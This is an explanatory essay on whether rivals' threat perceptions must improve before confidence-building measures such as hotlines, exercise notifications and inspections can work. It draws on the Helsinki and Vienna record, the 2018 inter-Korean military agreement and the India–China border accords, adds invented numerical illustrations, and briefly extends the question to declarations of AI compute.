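# Must threat perceptions shift before confidence-building measures can work? The Helsinki and Vienna record, and talks on AI and compute

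## What confidence-building measures are, and what a shift in threat perception means

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed or unilateral step that makes a state's military or technical activity more predictable to a rival without cutting its forces. Examples include hotlines between capitals, advance notice of military exercises, and exchanges of data on troops and weapons. States have most use for CBMs when they distrust each other, but that is also when they are least willing to adopt them, so there is a long-running dispute about timing.

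Suppose two neighbouring states have each built up an army along their common border. One proposes that every December the two governments swap lists of their military units, with the strength, main equipment and location of each. In the other state, the foreign ministry wants to sign now. Its officials argue that both armies plan for the worst because neither can tell an exercise from preparations for an attack, and that the lists would help. The generals want to wait until the neighbour has done something to show that it means no harm. They say that a hostile neighbour would use the list to pick targets and might send back a false one. The officials and the generals disagree about whether one side must come to see the other differently before the measure can work, whether the measure can bring that change about, or whether the change matters at all.

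### Measures, limits and verification

States used confidence-building measures (CBMs) before the term existed. Darilek, in *East–West Confidence-Building*, traces them in part to the European custom, from before the First World War, of inviting foreign observers to military exercises. They became deliberate policy during the Cold War, above all in Europe, where governments included them in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and, in stronger form, in the Stockholm Document of 1986 and the Vienna Document of 1990. From Stockholm on, negotiators used the term confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs) for CBMs meant to be militarily significant, binding and verifiable.

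An arms limit caps or cuts what a state owns, whereas under a CBM the state keeps its tanks and tells its neighbour about them. Under the United Nations (1988) guidelines, CBMs are neither a substitute for disarmament nor a precondition of it, and cannot by themselves reduce a state's military potential. The two neighbours could swap lists for twenty years and each remain as able to invade as before, though it might become harder to prepare an invasion unnoticed.

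CBMs also differ from the verification of limits, though both may bring foreign inspectors to a barracks. An inspector verifying a limit checks the number of tanks against an agreed ceiling, while an inspector under a CBM checks whether what is there matches what the host state announced. The host is free to announce any number. According to the United Nations guidelines, CBMs may make a disarmament agreement easier to verify, but they cannot replace verification.

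Macintosh (1996), in *Confidence building in the arms control process*, sorted the measures into three types:

- Information and communication measures pass on facts or open a channel. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is the standard example.
- Observation and inspection measures let the rival look for itself, as when a state invites foreign officers to watch an exercise.
- Constraint measures rule out or restrict certain conduct. The American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for instance, set operating procedures meant to reduce harassment between warships, such as simulated attacks.

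Darilek uses a finer list of five types (information, communication, notification, access and constraint), which fit fairly easily within Macintosh's three. Under either scheme, the types place different demands on a state. Information is easy to give but may be false. Inspection makes lying harder, but the inspectors see things the host would rather hide. Constraint limits a state's freedom of action, and Darilek reports that European negotiators found it the hardest type to agree on, and that officials eventually preferred cutting their forces to accepting tight restrictions on how they could use them. Because of these differences, a claim about whether threat perceptions must shift first may be true of a telephone line but not of a ban on large exercises, so it is better made about a particular type than about CBMs as a class.

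Writers also disagree about what counts as a CBM. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, includes unilateral and tacit steps as well as negotiated ones. Fisher, in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, describes a narrow school that admits only formal agreements on military openness, and a broad one that also admits economic, political and cultural steps. If trade deals and student exchanges count as CBMs, then most of what people mean by an improvement in relations is itself a CBM, and it hardly makes sense to ask which came first. The question makes sense only if CBMs are defined fairly narrowly. The definition at the top of this section is narrow enough because it is limited to military and technical activity.

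### Capability, intent and two kinds of shift

Threat perception is a state's estimate of the danger from a rival, covering both what the rival could do (capability) and what it wants to do (intent). A list of the rival's army units gives direct evidence of capability but at best indirect evidence of intent, for example that no unit has moved up to the border.

In a 2013 article on how states judge their adversaries, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo distinguishes three kinds of intent. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like more power but holds back when the likely losses look high. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position. A CBM might prevent a war with an opportunistic state without improving either side's opinion of the other. If notifications and inspections make a surprise attack harder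 to prepare, an opportunistic neighbour may decide against one even though its aims have not changed.

Observers often infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities or behaviour. One school of scholars holds that a large unilateral cut in a rival's forces is evidence of its plans, since a state bent on war would be reluctant to make it. Yarhi-Milo argues that different observers rely on different evidence. Intelligence services give priority to the rival's weapons stocks, which they have spent years learning to measure. Political leaders rely on their own theories and expectations and on vivid impressions, such as those from meeting the other side's leader in person. Yarhi-Milo found more support for this view than for its competitors in three cases: American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency, American assessments of it during Reagan's second term, and British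 assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. A state's threat perception may therefore not shift all at once, since a president may come home from a summit reassured while analysts, who see the same tank counts as last year, are not.

People who say that perceptions must "shift" before CBMs can work may mean either of two changes. The first is a shift in perceived intent, in which one state comes to think its rival is less likely to attack or exploit it. The second is a recognition of shared danger, in which both sides come to see that an accident or a misreading could hurt them, whatever each thinks of the other's intent.

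Two governments can come to recognise a shared danger without trusting each other more. Suppose a patrol from one of the two neighbours gets lost at night and crosses the border. The other side's artillery opens fire, the first side returns fire, and the commanders take an hour to stop it. The next morning neither government thinks better of the other, and both may well think worse. But both now know how a war could start that neither had ordered, and both have a new reason to want a telephone line between their headquarters.

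On Darilek's account, the Cuban missile crisis forced Washington and Moscow to confront how close they had come to nuclear war. Within a year, in 1963, the two governments set up a hotline, though the Cold War was far from over. Neither side needed to conclude that the other had become harmless in order to want a faster way of reaching it. Darilek also speaks of a "political thaw" after the crisis, so some softening in how each side saw the other may have helped, but he describes the thaw as a result of the fright the crisis caused.

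The two changes are easy to confuse, partly because the word "confidence" covers both. Fisher notes that Western theorists meant both greater certainty about what the other side's forces were doing and the mutual trust that would build on that certainty over time. The United Nations guidelines also mix the two. In one paragraph, confidence rests on a belief in the cooperative disposition of other states, which is a belief about intent. In another, a "centrally important task" of CBMs is to reduce the danger of misunderstanding, miscalculation and accidental war, which two states could work at even while each believed the other's intentions were hostile.

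### Four meanings of success

Whether CBMs "work" without a prior shift depends on what working means. At least four different things go under that name.

A measure may succeed in the sense that rivals agree to it, or in the sense that they then comply with it. Rivals fail to comply with measures they have agreed to more often than one might expect. Outsiders tend to know far more about agreement than about compliance, because signings are public. The think tank interface, writing about CBMs for cyberspace, finds that research on how states carry out the measures they have adopted remains limited.

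Success may also mean that the measure helps in a crisis, which even full compliance does not guarantee. The Stockholm rules required notice of an "alert", an exercise called without warning to the troops involved, only once it had begun. Darilek points out that a government could therefore stage a very large exercise during a crisis and badly frighten its neighbour without breaking any rule. Conversely, a state may help by departing from the letter of an agreement, for instance by waiving its quota and letting in more inspectors than it has to.

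Finally, a measure may change what the rivals believe about each other's intent. This is what most people take "building confidence" to mean, and it is the hardest of the four to show. Krepon credits CBMs with an essential role in improving East–West relations. Fisher is more careful. She writes that nobody has clearly established a causal link, and that CBMs may have caused a change of perceptions, added to one already under way, or made little difference. Darilek thinks the European negotiations did not produce fundamental political change. Two writers can reach opposite verdicts on the same treaty and both be right if one is counting agreements and the other is looking for changed beliefs.

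A change of belief may also not always be what a government should want. Darilek raises the possibility that a state announces an exercise, and even invites observers to it, as cover for a surprise attack. The measure would then have created false confidence. A better standard is that beliefs become more accurate, which will sometimes mean more alarm. If one of the two neighbours refuses an inspection it had promised to accept, the refusal warns the other, and the arrangement has served part of its purpose.

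The official aims of CSBMs were mostly of this sober sort. In *Building Confidence and Security in Europe*, Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues (1986) reduced the stated American and NATO objectives to three: inhibiting the threat of force for political intimidation, reducing misunderstanding and miscalculation, and making surprise attack less likely. A state could pursue all three with a rival it expected to remain hostile permanently.

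### Three strengths of "precondition"

The word "precondition" is just as imprecise. In its strongest sense, no CBM succeeds without a shift in threat perception, and one clear counterexample would disprove that. In a weaker sense, CBMs succeed more often with the shift than without it. A single case can't settle this weaker claim because it is about rates, and the history of CBMs offers few cases to compare. Fisher asks which conditions were essential in the European record and which only made things easier, and observes that nobody has weighed them comprehensively over time.

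In the remaining sense, whether a shift must come first depends on exposure, meaning what a state stands to lose from a measure if its rival proves hostile. A hotline exposes a state to very little, since the worst a hostile rival can do with it is lie or not answer. Sharing a list of unit locations exposes it to more. A promise to hold no large exercises could leave its army unready if the rival attacks. On this reading, a state can accept low-exposure measures with a rival it thinks hostile, and needs a shift in perceived intent only above some level of exposure. That level will vary with the state and its military position, and people who accept the general idea may still disagree about a particular proposal.

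Fisher makes a similar point in terms of "ripeness." Students of negotiation call a conflict ripe when both sides find the status quo bad enough, and agreement possible enough, to negotiate. Fisher suggests that more ambitious cooperation presumably takes more ripeness, while minor steps need only enough to get started. She adds that negotiating a CBM, carrying it out, and sustaining and extending it may each require different conditions. Ripeness is different from a shift in perceived intent. Fisher reports four conditions for ripeness from the foreign-policy scholar Richard Haass, none of which requires either side to think better of the other: both sides prefer a deal to no deal, their leaders are able to make one, the terms contain enough compromise for each side to get them accepted at home, and there is a process both can accept.

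Fisher also gives reason for caution about strong claims of necessity. In Europe, the two blocs tacitly accepted the postwar borders before they agreed their first joint CBMs. But India and Pakistan, and several states in the Middle East, put modest CBMs into practice without recognising each other's territorial claims, so the European sequence is not a general rule. This does not refute the view that perceptions must shift first, because accepting borders is not the same as believing in the other side's good intent.

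### Compute, and the three positions

Governments have already extended CBMs beyond troops and tanks. In a later United Nations report, experts on information technology advised states to consider the 1988 guidelines and to name contact points for serious incidents in computer networks. Artificial intelligence raises the same questions about compute, which means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, and the amount of calculation they perform. Governments discuss compute because the most capable systems need a great deal of it, and because chips and buildings are easier to count than software. Like the neighbours' list of army units, a declaration of compute reveals much more about the owner's capability than about its intentions.

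There are three positions on the timing of CBMs, whether for armies or for compute. Some people think perceptions must shift first, because a state that still thinks its rival is hostile will either refuse any measure that matters or sign it and not be reassured. They would side with the generals and wait. Others think measures can help create the shift, because repeated compliance gives each side evidence about the other that it could not get by waiting. They would sign the exchange of lists now. A third group thinks shared danger is enough, at least for measures against accidents and misreadings. They would install the telephone line at once, whether or not the lists were exchanged.

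## The case that perceptions must shift first

The generals who want to wait argue that a confidence-building measure exposes the state that accepts it, and that a state accepts exposure only if it thinks its rival is unlikely to exploit it. Because rivals usually start out thinking exploitation quite likely, the generals conclude that perceptions of intent must change somewhat before a state will sign.

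The first step is easy to accept for most measures beyond a hotline. The second rests on ordinary prudence, because a government that wrongly trusts its neighbour may lose a war, which is far worse than the inconvenience of wrongly distrusting it. The third is the weakest, because it depends on how much trust the measure needs and how much the state already has.

The history of "open skies" fits the argument that perceptions must shift first. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, recounts how President Eisenhower proposed an agreement in 1955 under which each superpower would let the other fly over its territory without restriction and post observers at key sites to check exchanged military data. The Soviet Union denounced the plan as an attempt to legitimise espionage. Governments signed a Treaty on Open Skies, with much the same measure, only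 in 1992, when the Cold War was over and the two sides were no longer enemies. But satellites had by then photographed both sides' territory for three decades, so an overflight revealed far less than it would have in 1955. The episode therefore can't separate the effect of greater trust from the effect of having less left to reveal.

### How much trust a measure needs

One can treat the second step as a bet. The calculation below is an invented illustration, not a formula from the literature. Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival is peaceful, G what the state gains from the measure if the rival is peaceful, and L what it loses if the rival is not. Not signing is worth zero. Signing is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if

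p > L / (L + G)

If a promise to hold no large exercises has L = 4 and G = 1, the threshold is 4/5, so the state should sign only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful. If a hotline has L = 0.2 and G = 1, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 per cent. A state that gives its rival even odds of being peaceful should therefore install the hotline now but refuse the exercise ban until its estimate rises above 80 per cent.

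The third step of the argument therefore holds only where the threshold is above the state's present estimate. Negotiators can lower the threshold without changing anyone's estimate. If they exempt the most vulnerable border district from the exercise ban, and L falls from 4 to 1, the state needs only a little better than even odds. Each state's estimate must exceed its own threshold. The state with the weaker army or the more exposed capital will usually have the higher L, and may refuse long after the other is ready.

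The sum treats every rival as either peaceful or hostile, which omits the opportunist who attacks only when the odds are good. It assumes that a measure brings no gain if the rival is hostile, which is wrong for measures against accidents. It also holds p at its value at signing. People who think measures can create the shift expect p to rise afterwards and would count that rise as part of the gain.

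### Ripeness and the sceptics

Fisher gives the fullest account of preconditions, which only partly supports the generals. She sorts the factors that helped in Europe into context (two roughly equal blocs, strong states, civilian control of most armies), process (slow talks that drew little public attention and were tied to bargaining over trade and politics) and political events. In her judgement, context and process may have been necessary, but they do not appear to have been enough to start confidence-building or to push it towards militarily more significant measures. Changes in East–West politics seem to have been needed for that. She concludes that timing is critical and that even limited attempts may fail where conditions are not ripe.

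What has to be ripe is another matter. Haass's four conditions, as the previous section noted, do not require either side to think better of the other. Fisher also reports a list that Ariel Levite and Emily Landau drew up in 1997 for the Middle East:

- Both sides find the status quo uncomfortable and see that they must cooperate to relieve it.
- Both recognise that their own distrust and suspicion are part of what makes it uncomfortable.
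- Both are willing to negotiate, which implies some direct contact, however shallow.
- Both have leaders strong enough to win support at home and unafraid of starting talks.
- Technology and geography suit the measure.

This list presupposes distrust. The second item requires the two sides to agree that distrust is harming them, which they can do while each thinks the other deserves it. Levite and Landau argue that CBMs have always emerged amid profound distrust.

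Fisher comes closer to the generals' view when she cites studies of negotiation by William Zartman and Maureen Berman, who hold that a dispute may not be negotiable until both parties see their common interest in a solution as larger than their conflicting interests. This is a change in how each side perceives its interests, and a government can make it while still expecting its neighbour to cheat.

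The strategist Colin Gray made a harsher case in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that the reasons states might go to war also prevent them from agreeing on arms control that would matter, so they can reach such agreements only when they have little need of them.

The usual evidence is the history of nuclear arsenals after the Cold War. In *To Tango Alone*, written while he was a US Assistant Secretary of State, Ford (2020) describes how the nuclear powers made deep cuts once tensions had eased, until the American arsenal was about 13 per cent of its Cold War peak. By the mid-2000s most of the surplus was gone, and the threat perceptions that remained impeded further cuts. Ford faults the Obama administration for assuming that Russia and China would follow an American example. But he was defending his own government's change of course, and Washington and Moscow did sign the New START treaty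 in 2010, two years after Russia's war with Georgia. The broad pattern still fits Gray's paradox.

The paradox applies less clearly to CBMs. Gray had in mind limits on weapons, where L is large. Many pairs of states also fall between those that are sure to fight and those that have no reason to. They distrust each other but would rather avoid a war, and a measure with small L can be both available and useful to them. Fisher observes that CBMs outside Europe, as in Europe, have usually come before political relations were transformed. If so, the shift in perceptions that comes first can't be as large as a reconciliation.

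In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, Desjardins (1996) argued that advocates of CBMs had oversold them, underrating the obstacles to meaningful agreements and mostly ignoring the political and military consequences. She did not argue that CBMs are impossible between enemies. In her view, they take as much effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states, fail as easily, and produce far fewer substantial results. According to Fisher, the study also charged that specialists had taken to renaming all sorts of initiatives as CBMs, which moved the emphasis from military security to cooperation in general and might lead states to develop the process at the expense of their security.

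In the terms used above, Desjardins says G is smaller than people think. A smaller G raises the required confidence, just as a larger L does. If the exercise ban in the example is worth 0.5 instead of 1, the required confidence rises from 80 per cent to about 89.

James Macintosh's view is weaker than the one sometimes attributed to him, that confidence-building works only after perceptions have changed. His 1996 monograph, subtitled *A transformation view*, treats confidence-building as a process of exploring, negotiating and carrying out measures, which can end in new rules for how rivals deal with each other. A short description of this approach on *Talk:Confidence-building measures*, the discussion page behind a Wikipedia article, is probably his, since it follows an offer to write one from a contributor giving his name as Jim Macintosh. According to the description, the process can focus,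 amplify and structure the potential for a positive transformation "when conditions are supportive". Supportive conditions might mean a new leader or a damaging stalemate as well as a better opinion of the rival, and a process that amplifies a change does more than follow it. The description also has the process begin inside a "traditionally antagonistic" relationship. Macintosh therefore belongs with those who think confidence-building measures work better in good conditions, and perhaps partly agrees with those who think the measures help create such conditions.

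Lachowski states most plainly that politics comes first. He writes that CBMs are part of the outcome of a wider process in which states reshape their relations, and do not create that process. He calls confidence "a fair-weather feature" that can hardly exist in a crisis. Outside Europe, he finds that states pursue basic confidence-building mainly in regions that already have a good deal of security dialogue or have no strong reason for an arms race, as Gray would expect. In 2004, he wrote that confidence-building in Korea, South Asia and the Middle East had hardly gone beyond discussion and proposals.

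That last claim is too strong. Fisher had already reported modest measures in South Asia and the Middle East, and Lachowski himself notes that India and Pakistan agreed in mid-2004 on a hotline, advance notice of missile tests and a continued moratorium on testing nuclear warheads. He also doesn't ask for much trust at the outset, since he thinks a group of states can begin once its members accept that peaceful relations serve them better than confrontation.

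The sceptics have a stronger case when they discuss what confidence-building measures (CBMs) achieve than when they discuss whether states will sign them. Ian Anthony, a former director of the European security programme at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that attention to military factors can at most freeze an unsatisfactory status quo, and that restoring political trust requires a different process. Fisher thinks that if states carry out military CBMs in isolation, animosity may cancel most of the measures' good influence on perceptions. According to *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024), a study of confidence-building in Cold War Europe, military exercises remained a point of conflict despite measures meant to prevent that. A government could accept all of this and still want the measures, if a frozen status quo is better than the likely alternative.

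### Korea, 2018 to 2025

The inter-Korean military agreement is a hard case for every side of this debate, because two states that had never signed a peace treaty accepted measures that left them considerably exposed. Their defence ministers signed it in Pyongyang on 19 September 2018, during a summit between Moon Jae-in and Kim Jong Un. Most of its terms were constraints, which took effect on 1 November. Both armies were to stop live artillery drills, and field exercises by regiments or larger units, within 5 kilometres of the Military Demarcation Line that divides the peninsula. Fixed-wing aircraft were to stay at least 20 kilometres from the line in the west and 40 in the east. Both navies were to stop live firing and manoeuvres in buffer zones off the two coasts. Each side also agreed to withdraw eleven guard posts from the Demilitarized Zone as a trial, and that December soldiers from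 each side crossed the line to verify the other's withdrawals.

The no-fly zones were Seoul's main sacrifice. The capital lies within range of North Korean artillery, and South Korean critics complained that the zones kept surveillance aircraft away from the guns that most needed watching.

A change of mood did come first. In 2017 North Korea had tested intercontinental missiles and its most powerful nuclear device. In February 2018 it sent a delegation to the Winter Olympics in the South, and in April the two leaders met at Panmunjom and promised to end hostile acts. Moon had come to office favouring engagement. This sequence fits the generals' argument, but the shift was only a few months old and went deepest in Moon's own circle. South Korean conservatives did not share it. This division recalls Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders and intelligence services judge an adversary on different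 evidence, and it suggests that high-exposure measures can be risky when they rest on one leader's estimate.

The agreement weakened and then collapsed. North Korean coastal artillery fired inside the western buffer zone in November 2019, after nuclear talks between Washington and Pyongyang had broken down. Moon's conservative successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, took office in May 2022, and that December North Korean drones flew into the South's airspace. On 21 November 2023 North Korea put a spy satellite into orbit. Seoul suspended the no-fly clause the next day. A day later Pyongyang announced it would no longer observe any of the agreement, and it moved troops and weapons back to the guard posts. In June 2024, after the North sent balloons full of rubbish across the border, Seoul suspended the rest of the agreement until the two sides had restored mutual trust.

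South Korea's conduct fits the threshold quite well. When its opinion of the North worsened, it first dropped the clause that exposed it most and kept the others for another six months. The condition it set in 2024 is almost word for word the generals' position. The North's conduct fits less well. In April 2023 it stopped answering the inter-Korean hotlines, although answering them exposed it to almost no risk. A low threshold does not help if one side sees nothing to gain from talking, and a better opinion of Seoul's intentions might not have given the North a reason to talk.

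Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, has tried to put confidence-building measures first. He stopped the propaganda broadcasts across the border within days, and on 15 August he promised to restore the 2018 agreement in stages, beginning with steps the South could take alone. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, had said in July that Pyongyang had no interest in any proposal from Seoul. Lee could show restraint before the North changed its view of him, but he could not restore a joint agreement without that change.

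### The India–China border, 1993 to 2025

India and China fought a border war in 1962 and have never agreed where the border runs. In September 1993 they signed an agreement to respect the Line of Actual Control, the working boundary between their armies, without giving up their claims. They also agreed not to use or threaten force, and to keep their forces near the line to a minimum. In a second agreement, in November 1996, they undertook to avoid exercises of more than one division (about 15,000 troops) near the line and to give notice of any above about 5,000. Combat aircraft were to stay 10 kilometres from the line, and neither side was to open fire within 2 kilometres of it.

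In the India-China case, a political change clearly preceded the measures. Rajiv Gandhi went to Beijing in December 1988, the first visit by an Indian prime minister in 34 years, and India in effect dropped its demand that the two countries settle the border before improving other ties. But this was a change in policy on how to live with the dispute. Neither government had given up its claims, and the new policy did not require either to believe that the other had.

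The negotiators acknowledged in the 1996 text that some provisions would take full effect only once the two sides agreed on where the line ran, and they promised to exchange maps. They completed the exchange only for the middle sector, the least disputed. For a quarter of a century, patrols met, argued and sometimes scuffled on ground that both armies thought was theirs.

On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones and clubs. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own, the first combat deaths on that border since 1975. India's foreign minister said his soldiers had been carrying firearms but had not used them because of the border agreements. The agreements failed to prevent the clash but probably limited it. In September soldiers fired warning shots, the first gunfire in 45 years, and both armies kept tens of thousands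 of extra troops near the border.

Later events are hard to reconcile with the view that perceived intent must shift first. Commanders kept meeting throughout the standoff and negotiated withdrawals from one friction point after another. In October 2024 the two governments announced a patrolling arrangement for the last two, Depsang and Demchok, and their special representatives resumed border talks that December. An opinion article by a freelance writer in Samvada World argues that the episode proves CBMs are temporary, because they leave the territorial dispute alone, nobody enforces them, and China observes them when it suits. The article attributes China's withdrawal to the strain of keeping troops in the Himalayas, lost trade and investment, and a need for the resources elsewhere, rather than to any wish to mend relations. The writer offers little evidence about Chinese thinking. But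 if he is right, two distrustful states agreed on new measures without any improvement in perceived intent, because the standoff had become a burden. That is ripeness in Haass's sense, and it counts against the strong form of the claim while supporting the weak form.

A comparison from the same years supports the generals' case better. Lachowski records that China, Russia and three Central Asian states reached confidence-building and arms control agreements in 1996 and 1997. Nothing like Galwan has happened on those borders. China had signed boundary agreements with Moscow in 1991 and Kazakhstan in 1994, and it later settled its remaining boundaries with these states. It also had confidence-building measures with India, but no boundary settlement. The two sets of borders differ in other ways, including the balance of power and the terrain, but the contrast is what one would expect if measures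 last longer where rivals have already dealt with the disputes they might fight over.

### The problem of circularity

A critic can say that none of this tests the claim. If two rivals sign an agreement, defenders of the claim conclude that perceptions must have shifted. If the rivals don't sign, or the agreement collapses, defenders conclude that the conflict was not ripe or the shift was not real. Because the claim can be made to fit every outcome, a government can't use it to decide whether to wait.

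Haass's conditions are open to this charge. Three of the four follow from the signature itself, because two governments that sign freely must each prefer the accord to no accord, must have had leaders able to sign, and must have found a process that both could accept. Some of Levite and Landau's conditions are less open to it, since an outsider can establish beforehand whether the sides are in direct contact or whether the terrain suits inspection. But these conditions have the least to do with perception.

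To avoid circular reasoning, defenders need evidence of a shift that predates the measure, comes from outside the negotiation, and could have turned out the other way. Internal intelligence estimates and leaders' private papers would qualify if a researcher looks at both, and war plans, alert levels and troop deployments would also qualify. Defenders could also use what writers call costly signals, which are concessions in another field that a hostile state would have been reluctant to make, such as giving up a territorial claim. A fair test would include proposals that states refused, such as the open skies plan of 1955, as well as the treaties they signed. Defenders would also have to say in advance what would prove them wrong, most obviously a high-exposure measure that both sides signed and kept while each still rated the other as likely to attack in its own secret estimates.

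Korea offers a rough example of such evidence. The South Korean defence ministry publishes a white paper about every two years, and observers watch whether it calls the North Korean regime and military an enemy. The ministry dropped the word in the January 2019 edition, four months after the ministers signed the agreement in Pyongyang. It restored the word in February 2023, nine months before Seoul suspended the no-fly clause. White papers reflect the politics of the government in office, and officials may have changed their minds well before they changed the text. At face value, though, the dates suggest that South Korea's view of the North worsened before the agreement collapsed, but that the earlier improvement entered the official record only after the agreement was in force.

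## The case that measures can help create the shift

South Korea's defence ministry stopped calling the North an enemy only after the 2018 agreement was in force. Sceptics can attribute that timing to slow drafting. Supporters of early measures would suggest that some people in Seoul thought better of the North because of what it did under the agreement, such as letting South Korean soldiers check its abandoned guard posts. On this view, a state learns little about a rival by waiting, because the rival has few chances to show what it is like if nobody asks it to do anything.

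Kemp states this view most plainly in *Costly Signals*. Writing about Russia and Ukraine, he argues that confidence-building measures do not require trust beforehand, because their purpose is to create it. But a measure can fail at that purpose, so the argument also has to explain whose opinion changes and what changes it. Writers on the subject have given several different answers.

### Announced concessions

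In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War should start reducing tension on its own. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, his strategy, Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), addresses a problem that arises as a conflict sharpens. Each side's picture of the other hardens and communication gets more difficult, so the two are least able to reach an understanding when they most need one.

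GRIT avoids this problem by starting without a negotiation. A government announces that it wants to reduce tension, names a small concession, and sets a date for it. It makes the concession on that date even if the rival has promised nothing, and it invites a response but doesn't insist on one. The concession should be easy for the rival to check and small enough to leave the country able to defend itself. Osgood would have kept the nuclear deterrent throughout. If the rival responds, the government makes a somewhat larger concession. If the rival ignores the first concession, the government can try a second or a third, as Burgess and Burgess note. If the rival takes advantage, the government retaliates just enough to undo the gain, then goes back to making offers.

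Osgood wanted a run of kept promises to change the minds of the rival's leaders. One concession could be a trick, but a government that has done what it announced five times in a year is harder to call deceitful. Kemp gives two further reasons for announcing a step: a surprise friendly move may look like a ruse or a sign of weakness, and a rival that ignores a public offer damages its own reputation.

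The usual example is President Kennedy's announcement on 10 June 1963 that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states held none. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, the two governments made several small concessions to each other, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment", but the effect of the announcement is hard to separate from other causes. The missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months before, and they had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. The Americans had also finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, so they gave up little by pausing. Better evidence is scarce. *Reaching for ripeness* (Barkat, 2018) observed that researchers had studied negotiation extensively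 but had done little work on what leads parties to negotiate.

### Evidence that nobody is preparing an attack

Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian defence scholar who later became foreign minister, had a more modest idea. In a 1977 article with Karen Melander, he wrote of conveying "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats" (quoted by Fisher). On this view, mainly military analysts have to change their minds, and they do so by observing that the feared threats are absent.

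Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees one chance in ten that the neighbour's autumn exercise is cover for an attack. Inspectors would notice something amiss, such as field hospitals or stocks of live ammunition, in four out of five real preparations, and would never raise a false alarm. They visit and notice nothing. The analyst's estimate of the danger should now fall to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.92

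or about 2 per cent.

Inspections can work even if the neighbour is unfriendly, as long as it lets the inspectors in. But the analyst learns little about its intent from them, because a hostile neighbour with no plans to attack this autumn would pass as easily as a peaceful one. Twenty quiet autumns would be stronger evidence of peaceful intent, though inspections could also have deterred an opportunistic state for that long. Holst hoped for a further effect, closer to a habit than to evidence. In 1983 he wrote that such measures could carry a notion of shared interest, which he called common security.

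### Habits and shared practices

The political scientist Emanuel Adler took the idea of habit furthest. He borrowed Karl Deutsch's concept of a security community, a group of states that have stopped expecting to settle their disputes by war, and asked how states outside such a community could form one. In his work on the OSCE in the 1990s, he argued that practice was part of the answer. Officers and diplomats from former enemies met year after year at seminars and reviews and developed a common way of working. They learned how to word a notification, how to query an odd figure, and what reply the other side would accept. In time, without having to weigh the evidence and decide to trust each other, they came to treat these routines as normal between neighbours and thought less and less about surprise attack.

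In Adler's account, the people who change their minds are those who attend the meetings, mostly people of middle rank. They affect policy only if their superiors listen to them or they rise to the top themselves. Krepon, McCoy and Rudolph (1993), in *A Handbook of Confidence-Building Measures for Regional Security*, describe unofficial meetings with a similar purpose, such as those of the Dartmouth Group of American and Soviet experts during the Cold War and the Neemrana Group of Indians and Pakistanis from 1991. Emma Ashford, in the Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021), considers personal contacts the most overlooked CBMs. As an example of how easily they lapse, she cites the four high-level dialogues that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in 2017. Only one met the following year, and by 2019 all four had effectively ended.

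A routine can also last for decades without producing trust. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992. They still fought at Kargil in 1999 and fired missiles at each other in May 2025, and there is little sign that the lists have improved either side's opinion of the other. Adler could fairly reply that the exchange involves only a few diplomats once a year, which gives the two sides hardly any contact to learn from.

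### Costly signals

In the most exact account, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd argues that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A state changes its estimate of a rival's intent when the rival does something that a hostile state would probably have avoided.

The cost of a step matters less than whether a peaceful leader would be more willing to take it than a hostile one. Kemp uses "costly signal" partly for a step that exposes a leader to criticism at home, for instance for appeasing the enemy. If a hostile leader would face the same criticism and mind it no more than a peaceful one, the step doesn't show which kind of leader took it.

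An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A state puts the chance that its rival is peaceful at 0.3. It proposes a cheap measure, say a hotline, which 90 per cent of peaceful rivals and 80 per cent of hostile ones would accept. The rival accepts. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new estimate is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

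The state has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that it proposes inspections of military sites at short notice, like those Gorbachev accepted in 1986, and that 70 per cent of peaceful rivals but only 10 per cent of hostile ones would agree. If the rival agrees, the estimate becomes

0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

Refusals are informative too. If the rival refuses the hotline, the estimated probability that it is peaceful falls from 0.30 to about 0.18, a drop about five times as large as the rise after acceptance. This is perhaps the best argument for offering undemanding measures to a rival one distrusts, and it suggests how Seoul might have read North Korea's silence on the hotlines in 2023. If the rival refuses the inspections, the estimate falls to about 0.13, even though three in ten peaceful rivals would have refused them out of fear. A government that proposes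 a demanding measure too early may therefore mistake a frightened neighbour for a hostile one.

A measure that is safe enough to accept from a distrusted rival is usually one that a hostile rival would accept too, so it barely changes anyone's beliefs. At 30 per cent confidence, the state can accept the hotline, which needed only about 17 per cent in the previous section, but would learn little from doing so. It would learn a great deal from mutual inspections, but it may not dare to open its own bases. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, report that offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, regard this as a "Goldilocks problem" that states can rarely if ever solve.

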